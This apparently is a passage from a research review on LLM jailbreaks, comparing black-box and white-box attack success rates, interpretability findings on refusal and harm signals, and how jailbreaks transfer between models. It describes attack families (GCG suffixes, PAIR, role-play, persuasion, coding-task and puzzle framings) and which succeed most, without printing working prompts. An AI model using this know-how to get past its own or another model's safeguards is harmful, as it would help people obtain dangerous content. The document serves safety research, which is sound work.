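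Even an accurate count of queries would not show which attack is harder to carry out. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies limit how often customers can query their models and may suspend accounts that send repeated harmful requests. Someone who runs a local copy faces neither restriction and can search for as long as their hardware allows. Sixty queries to a local copy may therefore be easier to make than ten to a hosted model.

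For this reason, He and colleagues argue against adding all computation into one total. They compared how often 11 attacks succeeded within the same budget of calls to the target model, and counted calls to helper models separately. They included only attacks they treat as black-box, but their results show how much the black-box results in a comparison with white-box attacks depend on that budget.

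TAP, in which one model writes and revises framings for another, succeeded on 60.5% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B within five calls. A much simpler method, which sends randomly altered copies of the request, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the simpler method succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. A study comparing GCG with one of these methods could therefore reach a different conclusion about access to the model's internals depending on how many calls it allowed.

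The same attack can also have very different success rates in different studies. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another scenario, had a 99.0% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B in a study by He and colleagues. Hong and colleagues report an average of 27.5% across five local models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The studies used different requests, judges and limits on the number of tries, so the difference can't be traced to any one of these. But it is far larger than the difference Hong and colleagues found between black-box and white-box attacks.

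### Low averages and high worst cases on hosted models

The hosted models' results show what an attacker can do without the weights.

| Hosted model | Average of 16 attacks | Highest single attack | Average of the other 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 41.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 36.0% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.0% | 68.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.9% | 94.0% | 35.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 46.1% | 86.0% | 43.4% |
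| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.2% | 91.0% | 46.4% |

GPT-5.2 rarely gave harmful answers on average, but one attack got them for more than four in ten requests. Claude Sonnet 4 shows a similar pattern, and its highest rate is about six times its average. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a low average offers little protection if that method is easy to find. All of these models are now older than the leading ones, so the figures do not describe current products.

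GPTFuzzer, which uses readable jailbreaks, was the most successful attack on GPT-5.2. On Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Doubao, the most successful was CodeChameleon, which encodes the request and presents it as a programming task. CodeChameleon is a black-box attack but not deceptive framing in the strict sense, so not all of the highest rates in the table reflect the effect of readable wording.

About half of the 16 attacks use readable framings, such as stories, persuasion, the past tense or automated rewriting. Most of the others encode, translate or break up the request.

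| | Readable framings | Other black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted models** | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| **Local models** | 40.8% | 32.9% |

On the local models, the average rate for readable framings is close to the 42.3% rate for white-box attacks. The rates for individual framings range from 14.0% for persuasion to 84.6% for GPTFuzzer.

The other attacks did slightly better than the framings on the hosted models and worse on the local ones. This would make sense if larger models are better at reading encoded requests, as the theory of mismatched generalization suggests. But the evidence is weak, because the sorting is approximate and the advantage on the hosted models almost disappears without CodeChameleon.

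### Persuasion and gradient search

Nguyen and colleagues compare deceptive framing with gradient search more directly. In one of their eight attacks, a helper model rewrote each request using five persuasion techniques. The table compares this attack with GCG and AutoDAN over the study's 150 cases.

| Scoring method | Persuasion | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 62.0% | 66.0% | 63.3% |
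| Classifier | 6.7% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 judge | 52.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |

According to the Qwen3 judge, persuasion succeeded about twice as often as GCG. The judge's scores are a better indication than keyword matching of whether an attacker obtained anything useful, but GCG ranked higher under both other scoring methods.

Most of persuasion's lead also comes from one model, Vicuna-7B, where persuasion succeeded on every request and GCG on 34%, according to the Qwen3 judge. The margins were much smaller on Llama 2-7B (22% to 18%) and Qwen3-8B (36% to 28%). Without Vicuna, persuasion would lead by 29% to 23%, and with 100 cases for each attack, a six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

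The budgets were also unequal. Persuasion produced five answers per request, one for each technique, and the judge kept the best. GCG produced only one final answer, after up to 250 steps of gradient search. If the five answers were independent and all requests equally difficult, persuasion would need a success rate of only about 14% per answer to reach 52.7%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so this is only an illustration, but the extra answers could explain much of the gap. GCG used far more computation, however, so it isn't obvious what an equal budget would be.

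The Qwen3 model that judged the answers also wrote the persuasive rewordings. This might have biased the results in favour of persuasion, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test for this.

Under the Qwen3 judge, a readable framing scored highest on each model. On Llama 2-7B and Qwen3-8B, this was a science-fiction framing, which scored 30% and 50% with only one answer per request. AutoDAN came close on Qwen3-8B, at 46%. The science-fiction result is better evidence for deceptive framing than the persuasion result, because extra answers cannot explain it. But the classifier counted no successes for the science-fiction framing on any model, so this result also depends on which judge is used.

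Hong and colleagues' results for persuasion are far lower. On their five local models, persuasion again succeeded more often than GCG, on 14.0% of requests against 8.2%. But induced harmfulness was almost the same, at 3.6% for persuasion and 3.8% for GCG, and asking plainly would have worked better than either attack. The two studies therefore give little support for ranking persuasion above or below gradient search in general.

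### The 2025 comparison of attack families

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models. They grouped the attacks by how each one produces its prompts, not by the access it needs. For example, the family of attacks that learn from feedback includes both GCG and PAIR, although only GCG needs the model's weights.

The overall average success rates of PAIR, a black-box attack, and GCG, a white-box attack, are not directly comparable because they cover different models. PAIR's average of 0.64 covers all nine models, while GCG's average of 0.57 covers only the five whose internals were available. PAIR did well on the other four, including a success rate of 0.92 on DeepSeek-V3. On the five models that both attacks faced, GCG had the higher average, 0.57 compared with 0.53 for PAIR.

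The table shows averages for the same five models: Vicuna, ChatGLM3, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. These are all small and now old.

| Attack | Access, as the study classifies it | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LAA | Black-box | 0.85 |
| AutoDAN | White-box | 0.70 |
| Changing the output settings | White-box | 0.68 |
| GCG | White-box | 0.57 |
| TAP | Black-box | 0.57 |
| PAIR | Black-box | 0.53 |
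| GPTFuzzer | Black-box | 0.53 |
| COLD | White-box | 0.45 |
| Plain request | None | 0.40 |

LAA, which improves a human-written prompt by random search, had the highest success rate on all five models. Chu and colleagues conclude that highly effective attacks exist without access to a model's internals. However, LAA usually reads the model's word probabilities, which would make it grey-box by the definition used here. LAA is also not a purely readable framing, so its success is better evidence of the effect of search than of wording.

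Across all the attacks on these five models, the white-box average was 0.55 and the black-box average was 0.40. This supports the common claim more strongly than Hong and colleagues' results do, but the difference also depends on which attacks one includes. Three of the 12 black-box attacks encode the request or translate it into Zulu, and these averaged only 0.11 on models that often couldn't understand them. Without these three, the black-box average rises to 0.50. The white-box attack that changes output settings had 50 answers per request, while the other attacks had one final answer. Excluding it as well lowers the white-box average to 0.52, which removes almost all of the difference.

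Many of the attacks also did little better than plain requests. Black-box attacks and plain requests both had an average success rate of 0.40, partly because some of the questions were not clearly harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues showed. On Llama 3.1, plain requests succeeded at a rate of 0.39, PAIR at 0.41 and GCG at 0.48. Some older human-written jailbreaks scored 0, so adding them to a question made the model refuse when it might otherwise have answered.

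### Evidence from other comparisons

Wu and colleagues tested five sizes of DeepSeek model and found similarly small differences. GCG averaged 42.5%, compared with 39.7% for plain requests. A version of TAP, which doesn't use the model's internals, averaged 47.6%, and persuasion averaged only 18.3%. GCG did much better than plain requests only on the largest model, where it reached 55.3% versus 40.0%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models may be more vulnerable to gradient search.

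The paper reports the same five results twice, once for TAP as a white-box attack and once for a form of GCG classed as black-box. At least one of the labels must be wrong, and TAP doesn't use gradients in any case. The averages above leave out these duplicated results, but the error is a reason to give the study less weight.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) provides the clearest evidence that computed attacks are stronger. To compare attacks that differ in readability and computing cost on equal terms, it counts how often short sequences of tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text and uses these counts to check whether a jailbreak resembles text that someone might write. It then adapts popular attacks to pass this check.

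Under these rules, attacks that search over individual tokens did significantly better than attacks in which a language model writes the prompt, even though the rules should have favoured readable prompts. The successful attacks often relied on pairs of neighbouring tokens that are rare or absent in ordinary text. All the attacks succeeded less often on modern safety-trained models than earlier papers had reported.

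This result may differ from the others because the researchers adapted the computed attacks to the test, whereas large benchmarks often run each attack in a fixed form. If so, the benchmarks partly measure how well each attack happened to suit the models tested. But the result is from 2024, and automated rewriting depends on the language models that do the writing, and those models may have improved since then.

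### What tests of prompts leave out

All the comparisons on shared models are limited because black-box attacks already succeed so often on small open-weight models that access to the weights can add little. On Qwen3-8B, GPTFuzzer reached a 97% success rate, so no other attack could have beaten it by more than three points. White-box access might matter much more on a model that resists nearly all framings. But several of the most resistant models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, are closed, so outside researchers cannot run white-box attacks on them.

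The comparisons also cover only attacks on the prompt. Someone who has the model's weights can also alter or retrain it, as *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* notes, and then does not need to deceive it.

Benchmarks usually exclude lasting changes to the model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, assume that attackers cannot retrain the model, because they want to measure weaknesses in the model's own behaviour. Hong and colleagues also exclude such changes, which they treat as a separate threat from prompting. They note that the changes may make a model less useful for ordinary tasks, which could make them less valuable to an attacker. White-box attacks raised the best success rates in their study by six points, but this gain measures only how much the internals helped with prompts, so it understates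 what an attacker can do with the weights.

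## Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also use white-box access to find out why black-box attacks work. They can tell from a model's reply whether a framing succeeded, and may be able to learn how from its internal states. The main question is whether the model fails to recognize a reframed request as harmful, or recognizes it and answers anyway.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the model fails to detect the harm, developers have to train it to detect harm under more kinds of framing. If it detects the harm but still answers, they have to make its refusals depend more closely on that detection.

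### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which reflects the token and the text before it. We can think of each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some properties of text correspond roughly to directions in this space, so the more strongly a text has one of these properties, the further its activations lie in that direction.

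Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that tracks refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compared the average activations:

*r* = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

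Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then *r* would be (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. The researchers calculated *r* at many layers and token positions and kept the version that best controlled refusal.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies a direction in models' activations that is associated with refusal. Removing this direction made a model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga. Since the requests had not changed, the direction must influence refusal and not just accompany it.

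Arditi and colleagues also examined how one adversarial suffix affected the smallest model. The suffix reduced the refusal signal to about the level for harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to this signal normally drew on the harmful request. With the adversarial suffix present, they drew mainly on the suffix.

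That experiment did not involve deceptive framing and cannot show whether the model recognized the harm. The harmful requests were also the ones the models refused, so *r* may mix a sense of harm with a decision to refuse. The researchers acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

Later work found that more than one direction affects refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains every positively weighted combination of several basic directions, and each combination affects refusal.

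*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Their similarity was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Even so, adding any of them had much the same effect. The model refused harmful requests more often, but it also refused harmless ones more often. The paper attributes this to a core that all the refusals share, plus features that shape the style of each kind. A single direction can therefore have a large effect on refusal without being the whole mechanism, and a study that measures only one direction may miss part of a framing's effect.

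Some evidence suggests that a narrow refusal mechanism also makes a model easier to deceive with words. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually disabled the neurons most responsible for refusal while training models to refuse without them. The resulting models were harder to attack through their internals and resisted a broad range of black-box jailbreaks that the training had not targeted. The extra refusal training may explain part of the improvement.

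### Harm recognition and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. They measured activations at the last token of the request and at the end of the formatting between the request and the answer.

At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request resembled other harmful requests even if the model answered it. At the end of the formatting, they grouped by whether the model answered, so a harmful request that the model answered resembled the harmless requests it answered.

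Zhao and colleagues note that this pattern could also arise if the model had misjudged the harm by the time it reached the later position. To test this, they added each direction to the activations for harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to yes, but adding the refusal direction generally left it at no. The refusal direction therefore made the model refuse without generally changing its judgement of harm. According to their slides, the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

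Jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but some left the harm signal strong. For example, Zhao and colleagues could use Qwen2's own harm signal to identify 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken it as harmful, so the model answered most of these prompts despite an internal sign of harm. Llama Guard 3, a separate filter, identified 17.8%.

This result fits competing objectives, since an appeal to helpfulness could outweigh a harm signal that is still present. It also fits one form of mismatched generalization, in which the model's detection of harm generalizes to an unfamiliar framing but its refusals do not. Finding a harm signal therefore does not distinguish between the two theories.

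### Different framings have different effects

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of successful jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: those that give the model a persona, those produced by the automated rewriting method PAIR, and those that turn the request into a coding task. The table summarizes the results for Llama, and Qwen's were similar.

| Framing | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
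|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Automated rewriting | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Coding task | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The framing therefore affects whether the model represents a request as harmful. With a persona, it represented the request as harmful but not as one to refuse. With a coding task, it did neither, as mismatched generalization would predict for an unfamiliar format. The rewriting result is harder to explain, because the model answered even though its refusal signal was active. The result also conflicts with Chua and colleagues' general statement that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The single direction they measured may not have captured all of the refusal mechanism.

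For each kind of attack, the researchers measured the signals at the token in the answer where they peaked. For the persona and rewriting attacks, the signals were about as strong as in other harmful answers, so the model detected harmful content as it produced it, but by then it had begun to comply. This supports the theory of shallow safety alignment, which holds that safety training mostly affects the opening of an answer.

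Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that the harm and refusal signals would appear together. On Llama, the attack success rate fell from 65.5% to 1.0% for persuasion and from 47.0% to 6.0% for PAIR, but only from 35.0% to 29.0% for the coding attack. The smaller drop may be because the coding task leaves little harm signal to connect to a refusal.

However, ordinary refusal training on the same examples reduced the rates for persuasion and PAIR to 3.7% and 4.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on linking the signals. Linking them had a clearer benefit on harmless requests, of which the model refused only 3.5% in one test, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training.

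### Role-play, from the request to the answer

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied a readable framing in the most detail. They put harmful requests into four role-play settings: academic research, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical analysis. They paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Across four open-weight models and two sets of requests, refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% for plain requests and from 0% to 10.4% under role-play.

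To see what happened to the harm signal, they compared two differences in average activation. Let *r* be the difference between harmful and harmless requests when asked plainly, and *d* the same difference under role-play. The share of the original signal that remains is

score = (*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A score near 1 means the signal is about as strong as for plain requests, and a score near 0 means that little of it remains.

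The researchers calculated the score for requests that the models refused when asked plainly. When role-play removed the refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. It seems that the models detected the harm but too little of that information reached the answer.

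The high score at the request shows that the model represented the request as harmful while processing it, but not that it still did so after processing the whole framing. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at the request cannot reflect any instructions that come after it. The signal was also fairly weak when the model refused, so a weak signal does not by itself determine whether the model complies.

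Reversing the internal change at the start of the answer restored refusals, in some settings to 100%. Chowdhury and colleagues built and tested these edits on the same requests, but they also ran tests on requests they had set aside. In one of those tests, they replaced the output of three attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with their output when the role-play had no scenario, and harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points. The opposite replacement raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

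These tests show that the activations affect refusal, but they don't show that role-play works by blocking a harm signal. Some edits also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests, in one comparison by 33.5 points for Llama and 87.4 for Gemma, so an edit could restore refusals just by making the model refuse more of everything.

### A jailbreak step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the order of events in one jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which are active when the text involves a recognizable concept. They mapped how the features influenced one another, then tested their account by changing some of the features in the original model.

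The jailbreak asked for instructions for making a weapon but hid the key word in a simple puzzle, which makes it a borderline case of deceptive framing. When someone asked plainly, features for the weapon and for making it combined to activate features for dangerous requests, which led to a refusal. The jailbreak produced a different sequence:

1. The model worked out the hidden word in separate pieces and wrote it down, without first forming the concept that the word stands for. It therefore had no chance to recognize the request as harmful at this stage.
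2. With the word now in its answer, the model represented the subject but didn't connect it to the request for instructions. The two most relevant features for harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of their level for the plain request.
3. The model began its answer by restating the request. Features for making the weapon then rose to about 80% of their level for the plain request.
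4. It continued anyway. The chance that it would switch to a refusal at this point was only about 5%, and as the sentence went on, grammar and consistency favoured finishing it.
5. When a new sentence began, the model declined to give detailed instructions.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, emphasizes that the model detected the danger well before it refused. But the model had at first failed to detect the danger, so this answer contains both kinds of failure. The early failure fits mismatched generalization, as well as the suggestion by Angell and colleagues that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent context. The later failure fits shallow safety alignment, because the model continued an answer it had already begun.

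An intervention by Lindsey and colleagues supports this account of the early failure. When they strongly activated a feature for making the weapon as soon as the word appeared, the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the chance of refusal to no more than 6%. The model seems to have failed at first to connect the weapon with what the user wanted done.

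A wider analysis in the same paper found that features for specific harms, which respond mostly to ordinary text, feed into general features for harmful requests in a chat. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to refusal. If so, a framing could block that connection even though the model still represents the harm.

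Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a follow-up that disguised the same word more crudely. The team had expected the model to come closer to complying, but it refused more often than when asked plainly. It even refused a harmless safety question with the same disguise. Features for making the weapon did not visibly contribute to these refusals. The model may have learned to refuse prompts that look like known jailbreaks, but the team found no direct evidence of this and calls its results preliminary.

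Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Their tracing did not cover what determines which tokens attention heads attend to, and it could not explain why the refusal features stayed weak after the word appeared. The tracing is good evidence that this sequence can occur, but not that it is common.

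### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so a refusal can fail at more points. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that this written reasoning disrupts simple attempts to control refusal through the model's activations.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. In reasoning models with poor safety results, the predicted chance of refusal rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, stayed high, then dropped sharply just before the answer. Models with better safety results, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

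The researchers interpret this as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment. But they trained the classifier on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so, like the original refusal direction, it may partly detect harm. Disabling a small set of attention heads reduced the attack success rate below 10% in poorly trained models, so those heads help cause the failure.

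*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. The refusal signals were similar while the models read a harmful request, but the reasoning models' signal fell at the first token they generated. Yin and colleagues studied the same three reasoning models and found the drop much later, at the end of the reasoning. The two papers measured refusal differently, so they may not have tracked the same signal.

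When Yang and colleagues made the models begin their reasoning with a single safety-related word, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 37.4% to 4.5% on the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the 7B model. This result extends the theory of shallow safety alignment from the first words of an answer to the first words of the reasoning.

A specially trained opening token worked even better on plain requests to the 8B model, cutting the rate to 2.2%. But on a set of jailbreaks that includes deceptive wording, it cut the rate only from 50.8% to 23.2%. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks often act earlier, by changing whether the model judges the request harmful. They did not measure that judgment, and evidence on role-play suggests otherwise. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues in which models gave harmful answers even when their written reasoning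 acknowledged the risk.

### Gaps in the evidence

Most of these measurements come from open-weight models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues found that their training method also worked on models with 70 billion and 72 billion parameters. Before that training, the coding attack succeeded on 68.8% of requests to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, about twice the rate for the 8-billion-parameter version. A framing that a small model cannot follow may work on a larger one, so findings about the internals of small models may not apply to larger ones.

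Outside researchers cannot examine the internals of the closed models that now resist deceptive framing best. It is therefore unclear whether those models recognize harm in more forms, refuse more reliably when they recognize it, or depend on guardrails to catch what they miss.

The studies also cover a narrow range of framings, mainly personas, role-play, persuasion, automated rewriting and coding tasks. They do not trace the internal effects of putting a request in the past tense or in verse, or of spreading it over several turns. Those framings may hide the harm from the model or only weaken its refusal, and their success rates alone are not enough to tell which.

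## Studies of transfer between models

When attacks transfer between models, an attacker can develop one using white-box access to an open-weight model, then use it against a closed model that offers only black-box access. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) noted that attacks that work on any input often work on other models too, so the attacker doesn't need the target's gradients, and that anyone can copy and use such attacks.

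Someone who writes a deceptive framing by hand can test it directly on the closed model. Transfer still helps, because preparing the framing on another model avoids repeated refusals that the company might notice. Transfer also explains how a framing shared online can work on several companies' products.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* counts a prompt as transferring if it gets a harmful answer from both the model it was made for (the source) and another model (the target). The prompt counts even if the target would have complied with the plain request, so a transfer rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the target gives harmful answers to the plain requests.

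### Jailbreak strength and model similarity

Angell and colleagues tried to predict when a jailbreak will transfer. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 published strategies, including role-play, persuasion, encodings and ready-made suffixes, to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, for about 2.07 million answers. The StrongREJECT judge scored every answer from 0 to 1.

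They summarize the ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ in two ways:

strength = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of *s*₁ to *s*₁₀

If a prompt gets nine refusals and one answer that scores 0.9, its strength is 0.09 but its success is 0.9. The difference matters because models often respond inconsistently to the same prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten responses included both the lowest and the highest possible score.

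The researchers also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations at the end of each one. For every prompt, they then found the 100 others with the closest activations. Each of these neighbours counts as a link, and the similarity of two models is

similarity = (links found in both models) / (links found in either model)

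Suppose two models have ten links each and share four. There are 16 distinct links (10 + 10 − 4), so the similarity is 4/16, or 0.25. The measure compares only which prompts are neighbours, so it works even if the models' activations have different lengths. Using harmless prompts keeps refusals from affecting the result.

Angell and colleagues used 20 models, which give 380 ways to choose a source and a different target. For each pair, they measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted whether it would succeed on the target, counting a score of at least 0.5 as success. Their measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

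Transfer was never low between very similar models, but it was sometimes high between dissimilar ones, so strong similarity seems to be sufficient for good transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were much more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

The researchers averaged the results for the two directions, so the 380 ordered pairs give only 190 distinct values, including 15 for pairs among the six largest models. The averages don't show whether jailbreaks transfer more easily from small models to large ones or from large to small. A high value shows that two models are vulnerable to the same prompts, but an attacker may still rarely succeed. A target that answers only 1% of the prompts could have a value near 1 if those prompts were also the strongest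 on the source.

Models may also be similar because they share training data or a developer, and either could explain the transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore tested whether making two models more alike would increase transfer. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests, using none of its answers to harmful requests or jailbreaks. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two.

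Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then succeeded more often on the model it imitated, whether they were existing prompts or suffixes that the researchers computed afterwards. The imitating model had become a better predictor of what would work on the target, which had not changed. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers need safeguards outside the model, since withholding the weights doesn't prevent this kind of imitation.

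The experiment is good evidence that imitating harmless answers increases transfer. It is weaker evidence that similar representations cause the increase, because imitation could also change a model's style, knowledge or readiness to follow instructions. Transfer did not correspond exactly to similarity, which the researchers attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. They also tested only three pairs, with one training setup.

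### Suffixes and images that failed to transfer

The 2023 study by Zou and colleagues that introduced GCG suggested that attacks transfer easily between models. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, suffixes developed on open-weight models succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim that suffixes transfer between models on 13 open-weight models. They measured how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful answers above the rate for plain requests. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4, and results on the open-weight models were inconsistent. For Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average rise was zero. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between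 Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in either direction.

The models that resisted transfer best had been trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, through reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization. Models trained only to copy example answers were much easier to attack with suffixes developed on other models, even some that refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably. How often a model refuses plain harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to whether a suffix will transfer to it.

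But many of these suffixes barely worked on their own source. On Llama 2 13B, suffixes computed on that model raised the rate by an average of 4 percentage points. Meade and colleagues also computed three suffixes on both Llama 2 models together, and two of the three got no harmful answers from either model. An attack that fails on its source has little to transfer, so some of these results show that GCG was weak rather than that its successes were specific to one model. This fits the finding by Angell and colleagues that a jailbreak's strength on the source matters for transfer. Each search ran for at most 24 hours, and longer ones might have found stronger suffixes.

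*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) compared suffixes that transfer with those that do not. Across models, transfer was most strongly related to how far a suffix moved the activations away from the refusal direction. This suggests that suffixes transfer when they affect a mechanism the models share, although the evidence is mainly correlational.

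The failure to transfer is even clearer for attacks that use images. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. They used gradients to alter an image until it made the attacked model answer harmful requests. The altered images worked every time on the attacked model but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same language model or image-processing component. Images made by attacking eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

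The images transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, the source and target models started from the same components and had overlapping training data. The images raised harmfulness scores on the targets from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. In another test, the targets were later versions of the source model, and the image's effect faded as training continued. After three passes through the data, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. Attacking eight models closely related to the target together produced strong transfer in most cases, but an outsider would rarely have that many close relatives of a closed model.

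Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image attacks are impossible. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a newer method with a 7-billion-parameter source model. GPT-5 answered 24% of the requests harmfully without the attack and 26% with it, while the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 30% to 20%. Without the no-attack rates, readers could easily have mistaken the 26% and 20% for evidence of successful transfer.

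### Whether readable framings transfer better than suffixes

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, argue that a jailbreak often fits its source model too closely. They removed a prompt's tokens one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's interpretation of the user's intent. In one example, a GCG suffix accounted for 63% of this influence on Llama 2 7B, leaving little for the words that revealed the harmful purpose. On Llama 2 13B, the same suffix accounted for only 35%, and those words had more influence.

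The readable text that PAIR, the automated rewriting method, had added to the same request also lost influence, falling from 67% to 43%. The effect of readable wording can therefore depend on the source model too. Across all 520 requests, the total change between the two models was about 40% larger for suffixes than for PAIR. Swapping the two halves of the added text also weakened both attacks on the source model.

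Lin and colleagues then sent GCG and PAIR prompts made on Llama 2 7B to six other models. The table gives the share of the 520 requests that the target did not refuse, according to keyword matching, and the average harmfulness of its answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Target | GCG: not refused | PAIR: not refused | GCG: harmfulness | PAIR: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% | 56.2% | 1.05 | 1.52 |
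| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 67.3% | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% | 79.6% | 3.23 | 1.89 |
| Mistral AI's 7B model | 96.1% | 81.8% | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 85.6% | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 72.1% | 1.53 | 1.77 |
| **Mean** | **43.7%** | **73.8%** | **1.98** | **2.01** |

By keyword matching, PAIR's readable prompts transferred much better on average than the suffixes, and more evenly across models. The suffixes did slightly better on two models but almost completely failed on the two Llama models. But the average harmfulness was nearly the same for both attacks. PAIR got more replies, though many contained little of use. Which attack looks better again depends on the judge, although PAIR was ahead on four of the six models by either measure.

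The table compares reduced versions of PAIR and GCG. Lin and colleagues ran PAIR without the model that normally judges its attempts, which may have lowered the quality of its prompts. They ran GCG without the option of computing one suffix on several models, which is meant to improve transfer.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* tested jailbreaks made for large models on small ones and found the opposite ranking. GCG suffixes had transfer rates of up to 0.88. AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, reached at most 0.53 and was usually below 0.2. The paper concludes that AutoDAN's prompts are more specific to the model they were made for.

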